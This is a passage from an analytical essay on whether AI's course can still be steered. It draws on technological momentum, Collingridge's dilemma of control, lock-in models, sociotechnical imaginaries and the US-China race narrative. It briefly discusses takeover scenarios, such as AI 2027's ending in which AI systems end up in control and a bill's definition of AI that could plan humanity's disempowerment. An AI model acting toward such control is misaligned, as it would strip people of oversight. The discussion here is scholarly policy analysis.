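Dafoe is cautious about how often such efforts succeed. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is an attractive idea, and his example is the seat belt, which engineers could in principle have invented before the car. But doing this requires someone to spot two workable paths, predict where each leads, and put in effort that the market would not have supplied anyway. The last condition can be hard to meet, as with a method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.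 Researchers worried about safety developed it, but chatbots that ignore instructions sell badly, so he thinks companies might have developed it about two years later regardless. He still considers safety research a very good bet. He directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so he has a professional stake in that research, though no obvious one in doubting its effects.

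His test helps identify where effort would matter. Companies will pay for AI that follows instructions, but they have much less reason to pay for AI that keeps their employees able to work without it.

The AI Futures Project's larger plan combines delay with a change of direction. The group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but could put it off until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, force AI laboratories to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. More of them would then hold power when superintelligence arrived, whatever the date.

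Delaying an outcome and preventing it can also be hard to tell apart. *Water Above the Ocean* answers the image of humanity as a stream running inevitably downhill by pointing out that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. In the worked example, the shared rule doesn't stop the abstainers' decline, but it delays the loss of their majority from year 23 to year 111, which is beyond the lifetime of anyone running one of those firms today.

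## How long does the chance to steer AI stay open?

A delay helps only if people can still change direction when it ends. Historians of technology have studied how that ability shrinks as a technical system grows, and the best-known account is in Thomas Hughes's history of electric power, *Networks of Power* (1983).

### Momentum in electric power

Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity system with a few large power stations and low prices, while London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes a Londoner who might toast bread, light the office, walk home under street lamps and read in the evening, each with a different kind of electricity.

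British engineers were as capable as those in Chicago, and some of their equipment came from the United States and Germany. The difference came from Parliament, which from 1882 passed laws that kept electricity companies within local boundaries, because a parish could not regulate a network that ran through neighbouring parishes. The engineers' professional body complained that these boundaries were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), these laws held back London's industry while Chicago's output rose quickly.

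As electricity systems matured, they began to influence society as well as being shaped by it. Universities trained engineers to run them, factories specialised in their parts, and banks had money tied up in them, so all of these groups had reasons to want the same kind of system to keep growing. Large power stations are also most profitable when customers use electricity at different times of day, which, as *Momentum* explains, encouraged companies to spread their grids across whole continents. Hughes called the resulting resistance to change "technological momentum".

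Hughes had studied something similar in the German chemical industry. In the 1920s IG Farben invested heavily in making petrol from coal. Oil then became so cheap that the process could not compete, but the company did not want to abandon its plant and experts. In December 1933 it secured a guaranteed price from the Nazi government. Hughes thought momentum had helped to push the company towards the regime, though later historians have revised parts of his account.

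Under determinism, London and Chicago should have ended up with similar systems, since they had the same science and machines. The idea of momentum allows the systems to differ at the start and explains why each then became hard to change. Momentum also has identifiable causes, such as loans, jobs and skills, so people can work against it. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes said that technology has "a tremendous momentum" and rarely swerves, but he rejected the idea that society is helpless.

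Mature systems can decline without a shock as large as a war, which Hughes thought was needed to break their momentum. *Reconfiguration, contestation, and decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) describes several that did. French railways carried more than 70% of the country's land freight in the 1920s and less than 40% by the 1970s. Britain's coal output fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to nine million in 2015, after clean-air laws, cheap gas and hostile governments had weakened the industry. Both declines took decades, and in both cases people had alternatives. Lorries replaced the trains, and gas and nuclear power replaced much of the coal.

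### The dilemma of control

In *The social control of technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge (1980) described the problem that momentum creates for governments. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, when it would be easy to control, and that by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

The EU ran into the early half of this dilemma with its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and organised it around particular uses of AI, such as recruitment. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act in 2024.

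Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling's 2018 reassessment, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, lists the features that worried him: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, huge irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He accepted that many small power stations might produce more expensive electricity than a few giant ones, because a country could abandon one small station without much loss.

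Genus and Stirling found that researchers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. They also note that he saw competition as an obstacle to control, because rivals who all imagine the same future race to perfect one technology and stop exploring alternatives. Their main criticism is that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful interests. They add that his preference for small, reversible steps is poorly suited to problems that need fast, large-scale change, such as global warming.

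Since 1980, regulation has worked better than the dilemma suggests. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that controls often arrived late but caught up. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads, then made manufacturers cut emissions. They could do this because new engines still emit gases that chemists understand. Nuclear power and aviation are more complicated, but a fairly small number of expert organisations run them, and almost everyone agrees that they need strict rules.

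AI fits neither pattern well. Parson, writing before chatbots became common, listed it among the technologies too loosely defined to regulate easily, because its effects depend so much on how people use it. There is no agreed way to measure how much influence people have lost over a company, as there is for exhaust emissions. Parson warns that catching up counts as success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. For harder cases, he recommends acting earlier, with controls that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn. He admits that this would shift some power from elected politicians to experts.

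### Lock-in and the urn

A simple game shows why an early push matters so much. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

The expected final share of red always equals its share in the urn now. Suppose someone adds one red ball before the first draw, so that the urn holds two red and one blue. With probability 2/3 the next draw is red and the share of red becomes 3/4. With probability 1/3 it is blue and the share becomes 2/4. The average is

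2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3

which is the share before the draw, and the same is true of every later draw. The extra ball has therefore raised red's expected final share from 50% to 67%.

If someone adds the ball when the urn already holds 50 of each colour, red's expected share rises only to 51/101, or about 50.5%. Raising it to 67% would take 50 extra red balls. By then, the final share also has about a 95% chance of falling between 40% and 60%.

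Economists use such models for technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. Each ball stands for a customer who chooses what others already use because trained staff, spare parts and software are available for it. In *Competing technologies, increasing returns, and lock-in by historical events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur argued that small accidents can decide which of two technologies takes over a market, and that the winner may have less long-run potential than the loser.

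Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the keyboard the standard example. Its layout dates from the 1870s, when the type bars of early typewriters tended to jam, and it survived because typists had learned it and offices bought the machines typists knew. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout, designed by August Dvorak, soon paid for itself.

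Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The Navy's tests had poor controls, and Dvorak, who held a patent on the layout, appears to have been involved in them. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists who retrained on his keyboard did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that the owner of a better technology can profit by subsidising its early users, a strategy the urn model leaves out.

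They later separated outcomes that people regret in hindsight from mistakes that people could have recognised and corrected at the time but did not. They argued that only such mistakes show that markets have failed, and they found few convincing examples. The history of railways partly supports them. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* uses track gauges to illustrate how early choices persist. But in 1886, railway companies in the American South agreed on a date and, over two days, moved one rail on some 11,500 miles of track so that their trains could run on northern lines. The companies all stood to gain from the change.

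Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about keyboards, and markets probably do escape many costly mistakes. But this is little reassurance about disempowerment. First, Collingridge feared outcomes that nobody could foresee and everybody later regrets, whether or not economists call them market failures. Second, Liebowitz and Margolis judge outcomes by economic efficiency. A company run entirely by AI could be cheaper for its owners and customers than any alternative, so the market would have no inefficiency to correct, even if people had lost control of the company.

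### What is becoming hard to change

AI's physical infrastructure has most of the features that worried Collingridge. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. It ranks Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By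 2030* (2026).

Collingridge called one danger in such forecasts the "hedging circle". As Genus and Stirling explain it, energy planners assumed generous growth in demand and built enough power stations to be safe. Consumers responded to the extra supply by using more, which made the forecast look correct. The same could happen with data centres, because a company that has built for forecast demand has to keep its machines in use, so it lowers its prices until customers find new uses for AI. The circle has limits, since shortages of grid connections and chip packaging will prevent some planned centres from ever opening.

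A data centre does not determine who is in charge. The same chips can run a model that drafts letters for an official to review or one that sends them without review. Heavy investment makes it expensive to give up AI, but requiring a person's approval would cost much less. The investment does add some pressure to remove that person, because a supplier can charge more for a service that replaces an employee than for one that helps them.

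A company can often switch model suppliers within days, but some traits may outlast any single model. Jedlička expects early choices about training data and instructions to leave "foundational imprints" that developers pass on to later systems.

Software is harder to judge. In October 2024 Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Programs tend to stay in use after the people who understand them are gone. In April 2020, when the pandemic swamped New Jersey's unemployment office, the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. AI makes this kind of lock-in less serious because it can read and rewrite neglected programs cheaply. But a company that uses AI for this comes to depend on it instead of on a few elderly programmers.

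The EU has meanwhile postponed its duties for high-risk AI. Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due to begin in August 2026 and now begin in December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices have moved from August 2027 to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Collingridge might have seen some reason for the delay, since rules without the missing technical standards would have been partly guesswork. But the Act as passed in 2024 exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers changed the design significantly. If that exemption moves with the date, employers have sixteen more months to buy recruitment software that the rules will not cover.

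### Does fast progress shorten the time?

In the urn model, only the number of draws matters, not how long they take. If the number of balls doubles every two years, it takes more than eleven years to grow from two to 100. If it doubles every nine months, it takes a little over four. A parliament needs about as long to pass a law in either case. The EU postponed its rules on AI in recruitment and credit scoring by sixteen months. At the recent pace, quarterly sales of AI computing power would more than triple in that time.

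Fast growth also makes rules on new equipment take effect sooner. If sales keep growing two and a half times a year, the chips sold in the latest twelve months account for about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. A rule that applied to every new chip would therefore cover about 60% of the total after one year and 84% after two. In an industry that did not grow and replaced a tenth of its equipment each year, the same rule would cover only 20% after two years. Rapid progress therefore leaves less time for small experiments, subsidies and good examples to influence the outcome, because each has less effect as the total grows, but it increases the reach of binding rules, if anyone can pass them. The pauses that developers announced in 2026 add only weeks, which is too little time for most legislation.

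Chips are also a poor measure of how far organisations have committed to AI. Most European firms have barely begun to use it, so in most offices a few early choices can still affect whether software advises or decides.

### Losing the people who could reverse course

Britain could move away from coal because engineers knew how to run gas and nuclear stations, and because voters and ministers could still choose them. An organisation that wants to take a decision back from AI needs people who can still make that decision. Ordinary momentum makes it harder to change course. Disempowerment could also leave no one able to do so, and Collingridge takes for granted in his remedies that someone will be able to.

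Skills can fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. Without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. It still suggests that keeping a skill depends more on practice than on the number of trained people. A profession with forty-year careers and an even spread of ages would still have half its members twenty years after it stopped hiring, but the skill might be lost much sooner if they all stopped practising.

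An institution can recover a lost skill while somebody elsewhere still has it. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, when satellite positioning seemed to make it pointless. It brought the training back about a decade later, partly because officers feared that an enemy could disable the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so there were still experts to consult. AI might also help by tutoring accountants or doctors in work that nobody alive had done unaided. People would then need AI's help to stop depending on it, which would work only as long as the systems followed instructions.

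Skill is also useless to people who have no say in how work is done. The Polish doctors could go back to working unaided if their hospitals, regulators or patients insisted. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people whose labour and taxes no longer matter will be unable to insist on anything. Earlier systems with great momentum did not take this power away from a whole society. The owners of power stations became influential, but they still needed workers, and governments still needed taxpayers.

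Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct therefore applies to staff as much as to machines. A hospital could have each doctor read a tenth of the scans without AI, and a bank could process its loans by hand for one week a year. Either would cost money, so a regulator would probably have to require it of every firm. Managers could also use the results to track how quickly their staff were losing the ability to work without AI. For example, the bank might take a week to clear its loans one year, two weeks the next and be unable to finish the year after.

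## Do claims that AI is inevitable help to make it so?

People with the skill and authority to change AI's course may never try if they think the course is fixed. Claims like the Mechanize founders' statement that the future of AI is already written could therefore help bring about the future they describe. STS researchers have studied this possibility mostly by comparing what governments expected of a technology with the policies they then made.

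### One technology, two national visions

Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard University gave this line of research its theory in *States of Knowledge* (2004), a collection she edited. Her term, co-production, means that people make technical knowledge and social order together. For example, a government that decides to regulate chemicals by their cancer risk needs laboratories to estimate the risk, and the estimates then give the regulator its authority over manufacturers. The social construction of technology (SCOT) explains a machine by the groups around it, while co-production also covers how those groups and their powers change as the machine develops.

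Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim proposed the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary in *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009). Jasanoff later defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. An imaginary therefore differs from a forecast, which may describe a future nobody wants, and from one person's dream, which lacks institutional support.

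Jasanoff and Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government treated it as a technology that might run out of control and presented itself as the responsible regulator that would contain it. South Korea's leaders saw it as "atoms for development". In 1972 President Park Chung Hee put an article in the constitution encouraging science and technology for economic growth.

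Nuclear liability laws in the United States and South Korea differed accordingly. The American system provides about $10 billion for the victims of a nuclear accident. South Korea capped liability in 1975 at 3 billion won, then worth $6.2 million. It raised the cap to 50 billion won in 2001, which was still less than a hundredth of the American figure. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades, while South Korea kept building them.

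The comparison can't show how much of this the visions caused. South Korea has hardly any fuel and was under authoritarian rule until the late 1980s, whereas the United States had plenty of coal, and rising costs were already putting utilities off reactors before the accident. The comparison does show that countries can adopt very different policies for the same technology. But both countries built many reactors, so the visions seem to have had more influence on how governments protected the public than on whether they adopted the technology. The Korean vision also met resistance, and the government eventually offered $300 million, plus an annual fee of $8.5 million, to a region willing to store nuclear waste.

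### Inevitability in AI policy

Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022) studied the imaginaries, or shared visions of the future, in the AI policy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they differed on its purpose and in their plans for it. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions create a "lock-in", because investments require returns and governments have to fulfil their promises. The governments cited AI's inevitability as a reason for the state to lead and spend, so believing in it did not make them passive.

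*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one manifesto from each of three camps in the debate over AI's risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, warns that superintelligence will probably wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on present harms to marginalised people. The paper compares how the three see the future and society, what role they give to science, and how much they think people can still change.

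They concluded that all three camps are deterministic, including DAIR, which explicitly rejects determinism. Each treats the future as settled unless people adopt its own remedy, whether that is a global "off switch", free markets or community control of research.

This stretches the word too far. A doctor who tells a smoker that he will become ill unless he quits is making a conditional prediction, which assumes that the smoker can quit. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a stronger objection when they say that each camp accepts only one remedy, which leaves little room for compromise. They acknowledge that three texts are a small sample and that their study doesn't explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

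*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) links claims about AI's future to the building of data centres. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper's example is Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres that President Donald Trump endorsed and its backers justified by the need to stay competitive. Some of those data centres would exist anyway, because companies have paying customers for AI, but a forecast of AGI can justify building far more than present customers need.

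### Is the race with China a fiction?

American politicians and executives who call AI unstoppable usually give China as the reason. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated talk of a race as a separate danger from the race itself, though they thought the talk reflected some real changes, such as China's ambitious national goals. By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, had become more sceptical. In a passage quoted by *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He says a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and almost everyone who tells the strong version of the story is in the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

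Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* sets out evidence that the Chinese government is not racing to build AGI. China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. However, the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and public plans can't rule out a secret programme.

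The story has been useful to American companies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm said a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also retells a report that in 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Politicians of both parties use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China.

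Others reply that the rivalry is real. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Zhang (2026) expected the most important bargaining between Washington and Beijing to concern chips, models and technical standards, which will underpin military power for decades. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that the first to reach AGI wins permanently.

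These positions are largely compatible, because Ó hÉigeartaigh's strongest evidence is against a race to a finish line, while his critics' strongest evidence is for a long contest over chips and weapons.

The lack of a finish line in the AI race does little to weaken the disempowerment argument. China's AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through many industries, and Trump's advisers came to define victory as getting the world to run on American technology. Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions adopting AI, so a contest between two countries over adoption is closer to their scenario than a race to build one superintelligent machine.

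Claims that countries are racing to build AI can also help start a race. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, including over Taiwan. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) do not think China is currently racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

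How much such beliefs matter depends on what each government wants. Suppose that each one values the possible outcomes as follows, with invented numbers:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

If a government thinks the other government will race with probability q, its expected payoff is 4(1 − q) from holding back and 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q from racing, so holding back is better when q is below one third. A lobbyist who persuades both governments that the probability is one half can therefore start a race that neither wanted.

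If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each government would race whatever it expected the other to do. The claim that the first country to AGI will dominate the world has this effect because it makes winning alone look more valuable. The story of the race can thus encourage racing in two ways, by making the rival look more likely to race and by making the prize look bigger. Reassurance from Beijing would help only with the expectation that China will race.

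### Who gains when AI seems inevitable?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, describes "the manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*. He argues that when executives say AGI is coming whatever anyone does, investors put in money because it seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff, so the forecast comes to look correct. O'Sullivan thinks the companies that build AI benefit most. They get high valuations and light supervision, and their leaders can pose as the only people responsible enough to be trusted with the technology.

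Governments may also benefit from claims that AI is inevitable. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the idea of an AI race with its own momentum gives them an excuse to do nothing about the AI that people already use.

Some of O'Sullivan's evidence is out of date. He writes that experts have always put human-level AI a couple of decades away, but in recent years the predicted date has moved closer, as Rendall and colleagues note. He also presents warnings of catastrophe as a way to keep regulation minimal. But by September 2026 Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were calling for more government oversight, and the president was resisting it. O'Sullivan could answer that large companies favor rules they help to write.

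His account of money and talent is more convincing, although money can't make a technique work. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build intelligent "fifth generation" computers. American writers warned that Japan would dominate the industry, and the United States and Britain started large programmes in response. The Japanese project ended without producing the machines it promised. Fear of a race led to real spending in three countries, but very little of the expected technology resulted.

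Self-interest doesn't explain why people with nothing to gain also think that technology runs by itself. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary uses Senator Bernie Sanders, a persistent critic of the technology billionaires, as his main example. On Zachary's reading, Sanders described AI in an October 2025 video lecture as an outside force acting on Americans. Scholars of technology mostly reject this view, but Zachary finds it in nearly every influential American who speaks about AI. He wonders whether the scholars have a public relations problem or whether the public suffers from "false consciousness", the Marxist term for not knowing what really drives one's beliefs.

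False consciousness seems unnecessary to explain why people believe AI is inevitable. Most people had no part in designing AI or in their employer's decision to buy it, so it reaches them from outside. A call-centre worker who says that nobody can stop AI may be describing her own position accurately, even if she is wrong about what a parliament could do.

Zachary also reports a criticism of these scholars by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote about 25 years ago that ideas such as interpretive flexibility are useful for reconstructing past choices but "seem distinctly impotent" for questions that people face now. This is partly fair. Pinch and Bijker could identify the groups that mattered to the bicycle because they already knew how it had developed. Someone deciding today whether to resist an AI system wants to know whether resistance will work, and they can't learn that from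 a history of bicycles.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Writing about gradual disempowerment might spread the fatalism that O'Sullivan describes, or it might prompt people to prevent disempowerment. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described both effects. He coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and in 1936 he had pointed out that predictions can also defeat themselves. His example was Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer, which helped to spread the trade unions that slowed their impoverishment.

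A forecast's accuracy is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose that 40% of firms would hand their purchasing to AI within ten years if nobody published a forecast, and that a famous forecast puts the figure at 80%. If worried managers hurry to automate and the figure reaches 60%, the forecast will have led a fifth of all firms to automate and still be wrong. If it instead alarms legislators into requiring human buyers and the figure falls to 20%, the forecast will be even less accurate because people acted on it.

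The disempowerment forecast could both help bring about disempowerment and help prevent it, because it gives people different reasons to act. A manager who reads that those who don't automate will be displaced may conclude that she should automate first, and a legislator may conclude that he should change the rules while he still can.

Warnings have started races before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new type of extremely powerful bomb was possible and that Germany might be interested. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. As Zachary notes, Germany never made a sustained effort to build the bomb, and Einstein came to regret signing. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* raises the possibility that a country might likewise create the AI race it says it is trying to avoid, and the question of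 what that country would do after winning.

Einstein's warning encouraged a race because the first country to build the bomb would have an enormous advantage. Gradual disempowerment offers no comparable advantage, since a state that automates first may be the first whose citizens lose their influence, so the argument should be less likely to start a race than a warning about superweapons. But a government that cares more about its own power than about its citizens' influence could still see it as a reason to automate faster.

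Forecasts can also present the future as a choice. The AI Futures Project gave its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* two endings. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes "Slowdown" as an ending in which safety regulation leads to beneficial AI, and "Race" as one in which AI systems end up in control. According to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, US Vice President JD Vance says he has read the scenario. This shows that such forecasts reach powerful people, but not which ending made the stronger impression on him.

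Some evidence suggests that grim forecasts don't stop everyone from acting. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said in September 2026 that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path, while supporting a law to change that path. In the King's College London survey, many people limited their use of AI although most thought it would be hard to avoid. But this evidence probably understates fatalism, because campaigners are easy to count and people who read a forecast and give up leave no record.

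### The American argument in 2026

The bill that Scholz supported was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Less than a year after describing AI as an outside force, Sanders was trying to stop part of it. The bill would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

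The bill uses the vocabulary of the disempowerment debate. One of its two definitions of superintelligence covers any system that can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". That describes a takeover, so it would not cover a thousand obedient purchasing programs. The other definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition is much closer to the AI that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because such a system could replace people in most of their roles even if it never disobeyed.

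Sanders and Casar also answer the argument about China. They accept that other countries might build superintelligence, which supporters of the race see as a reason to move faster. Their bill would instead commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

Trump has supported the race most consistently, though his view of the danger has changed. In July 2025 he wrote that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reported. On 14 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI, and in early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not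 leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

In about two months he went from denying the danger to accepting some management of it, but he still believed in the race with China. The vision of American dominance therefore has the institutional backing that Jasanoff's definition requires, but many Americans do not share it, including employees of the companies that are supposed to win the race. The administration has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Earlier in 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within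 days the Wall Street Journal reported that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks about AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

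## Who has the power to shape AI?

The people arguing over AI's course differ greatly in their power to change it. Trump can loosen export controls and Amodei can postpone a training run, while a call-centre worker who thinks nobody can stop AI may never meet anyone who decides how her employer uses it. Since the early 1990s, critics within the study of technology have complained that the social construction of technology (SCOT) approach overlooks people like her.

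### The people missing from the design

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes how research can serve some people and ignore others without anyone plotting against them. One of his examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers began developing in the late 1940s. Plant breeders produced firmer tomatoes that could survive the machine. Each harvester cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. Between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600, although they produced more tomatoes than before. Winner reported that mechanisation had eliminated some 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. The harvester was not the only cause, because in 1964 the US government ended a scheme that had supplied growers with Mexican workers.

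A SCOT study of the harvester could describe the engineers, breeders and growers in detail, stop when the design became standard, and never mention the pickers. Winner accused such studies of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice" in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993).

Winner also objected that SCOT scholars miss the deeper cultural and economic origins of technical choices and refuse to judge those choices. Philip Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* (1997), thinks most of these complaints concern what SCOT scholars chose to study, not how well they explained it. He makes an exception for the complaint about deeper origins. If the economy has already limited what engineers can consider, describing the groups involved in a design does not fully explain it.

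In 2002, Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman argued that the model wrongly treated groups as roughly equal participants, and proposed adding the formal and informal rules that give groups different resources and capacities. Researchers would then ask who can organise, who depends on whom for money or supplies, and who can force a dispute to close. These questions matter a great deal for AI because a few big customers can press a supplier directly, whereas a million call-centre workers first have to find one another, agree on a demand and pay for an organisation. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that each member of such a large group is tempted to leave this work to the others.

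### Interests built into technical standards

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argued that the design of a technology also preserves ruling interests. In *Democratic Rationalization* he uses the term "technical code" for the standards through which a society's values enter a design. Once engineers treat a standard as part of what the object is, people no longer notice that it was a choice.

His example is the steamboat boiler. After several deadly explosions in 1816, Philadelphia asked experts how to make boilers safer, but Congress did not pass effective laws until 1852. In the meantime, about 5,000 people died in steamboat accidents, yet passenger numbers kept rising, which the owners took as a sign of public confidence. Once the law required thicker walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell dramatically. Engineers had long known roughly what to do, so the delay was political. The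 rise in passenger numbers also shows why ChatGPT's growth should not be treated as public consent to everything AI companies do.

Feenberg finds a similar pattern in Britain's debate over the Factory Bill of 1844. Sir James Graham warned Parliament that shorter hours for women and children would be "fatal" in the race with foreign competitors. Parliament limited the hours anyway, and industry adapted by working people more intensively and, later, by relying on better-schooled adults. This is good evidence that predictions of competitive ruin can be wrong. But Britain was the world's leading industrial country and could take some risk, and its factories still needed people. Feenberg expects better designs to remove most conflicts between social demands and efficiency, as they did for boilers. A tool that let a manager check an AI system's decisions in seconds would be such a design. But if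 AI did the work better without any manager, keeping one would reduce efficiency under any design.

AI companies already write something like a technical code. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's instructions above the user's. If the business uses the model to assess job applicants, the applicants have no place in this order, although some of OpenAI's rules protect other people from harm. The ranking is sensible for many purposes, since a bank should be able to stop customers from talking its chatbot into a refund, but it is still one company's decision about whose wishes count.

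Managers make most of the decisions about AI in the firms that buy it. Feenberg calls their freedom to do so "operational autonomy". He explains in *Critical Constructivism* that shareholders and boards routinely leave authority to managers who meet their financial targets, and that these managers need not consult the people who live with the results. He contrasts this with collegial control, in which skilled staff such as teachers keep considerable independence and a formal right to advise. Teachers lose some of that independence where test scores and rankings replace their judgement. It would then be easier to replace them with software, because an administrator who looks only at scores may not notice what else is lost.

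### How SCOT answers its critics

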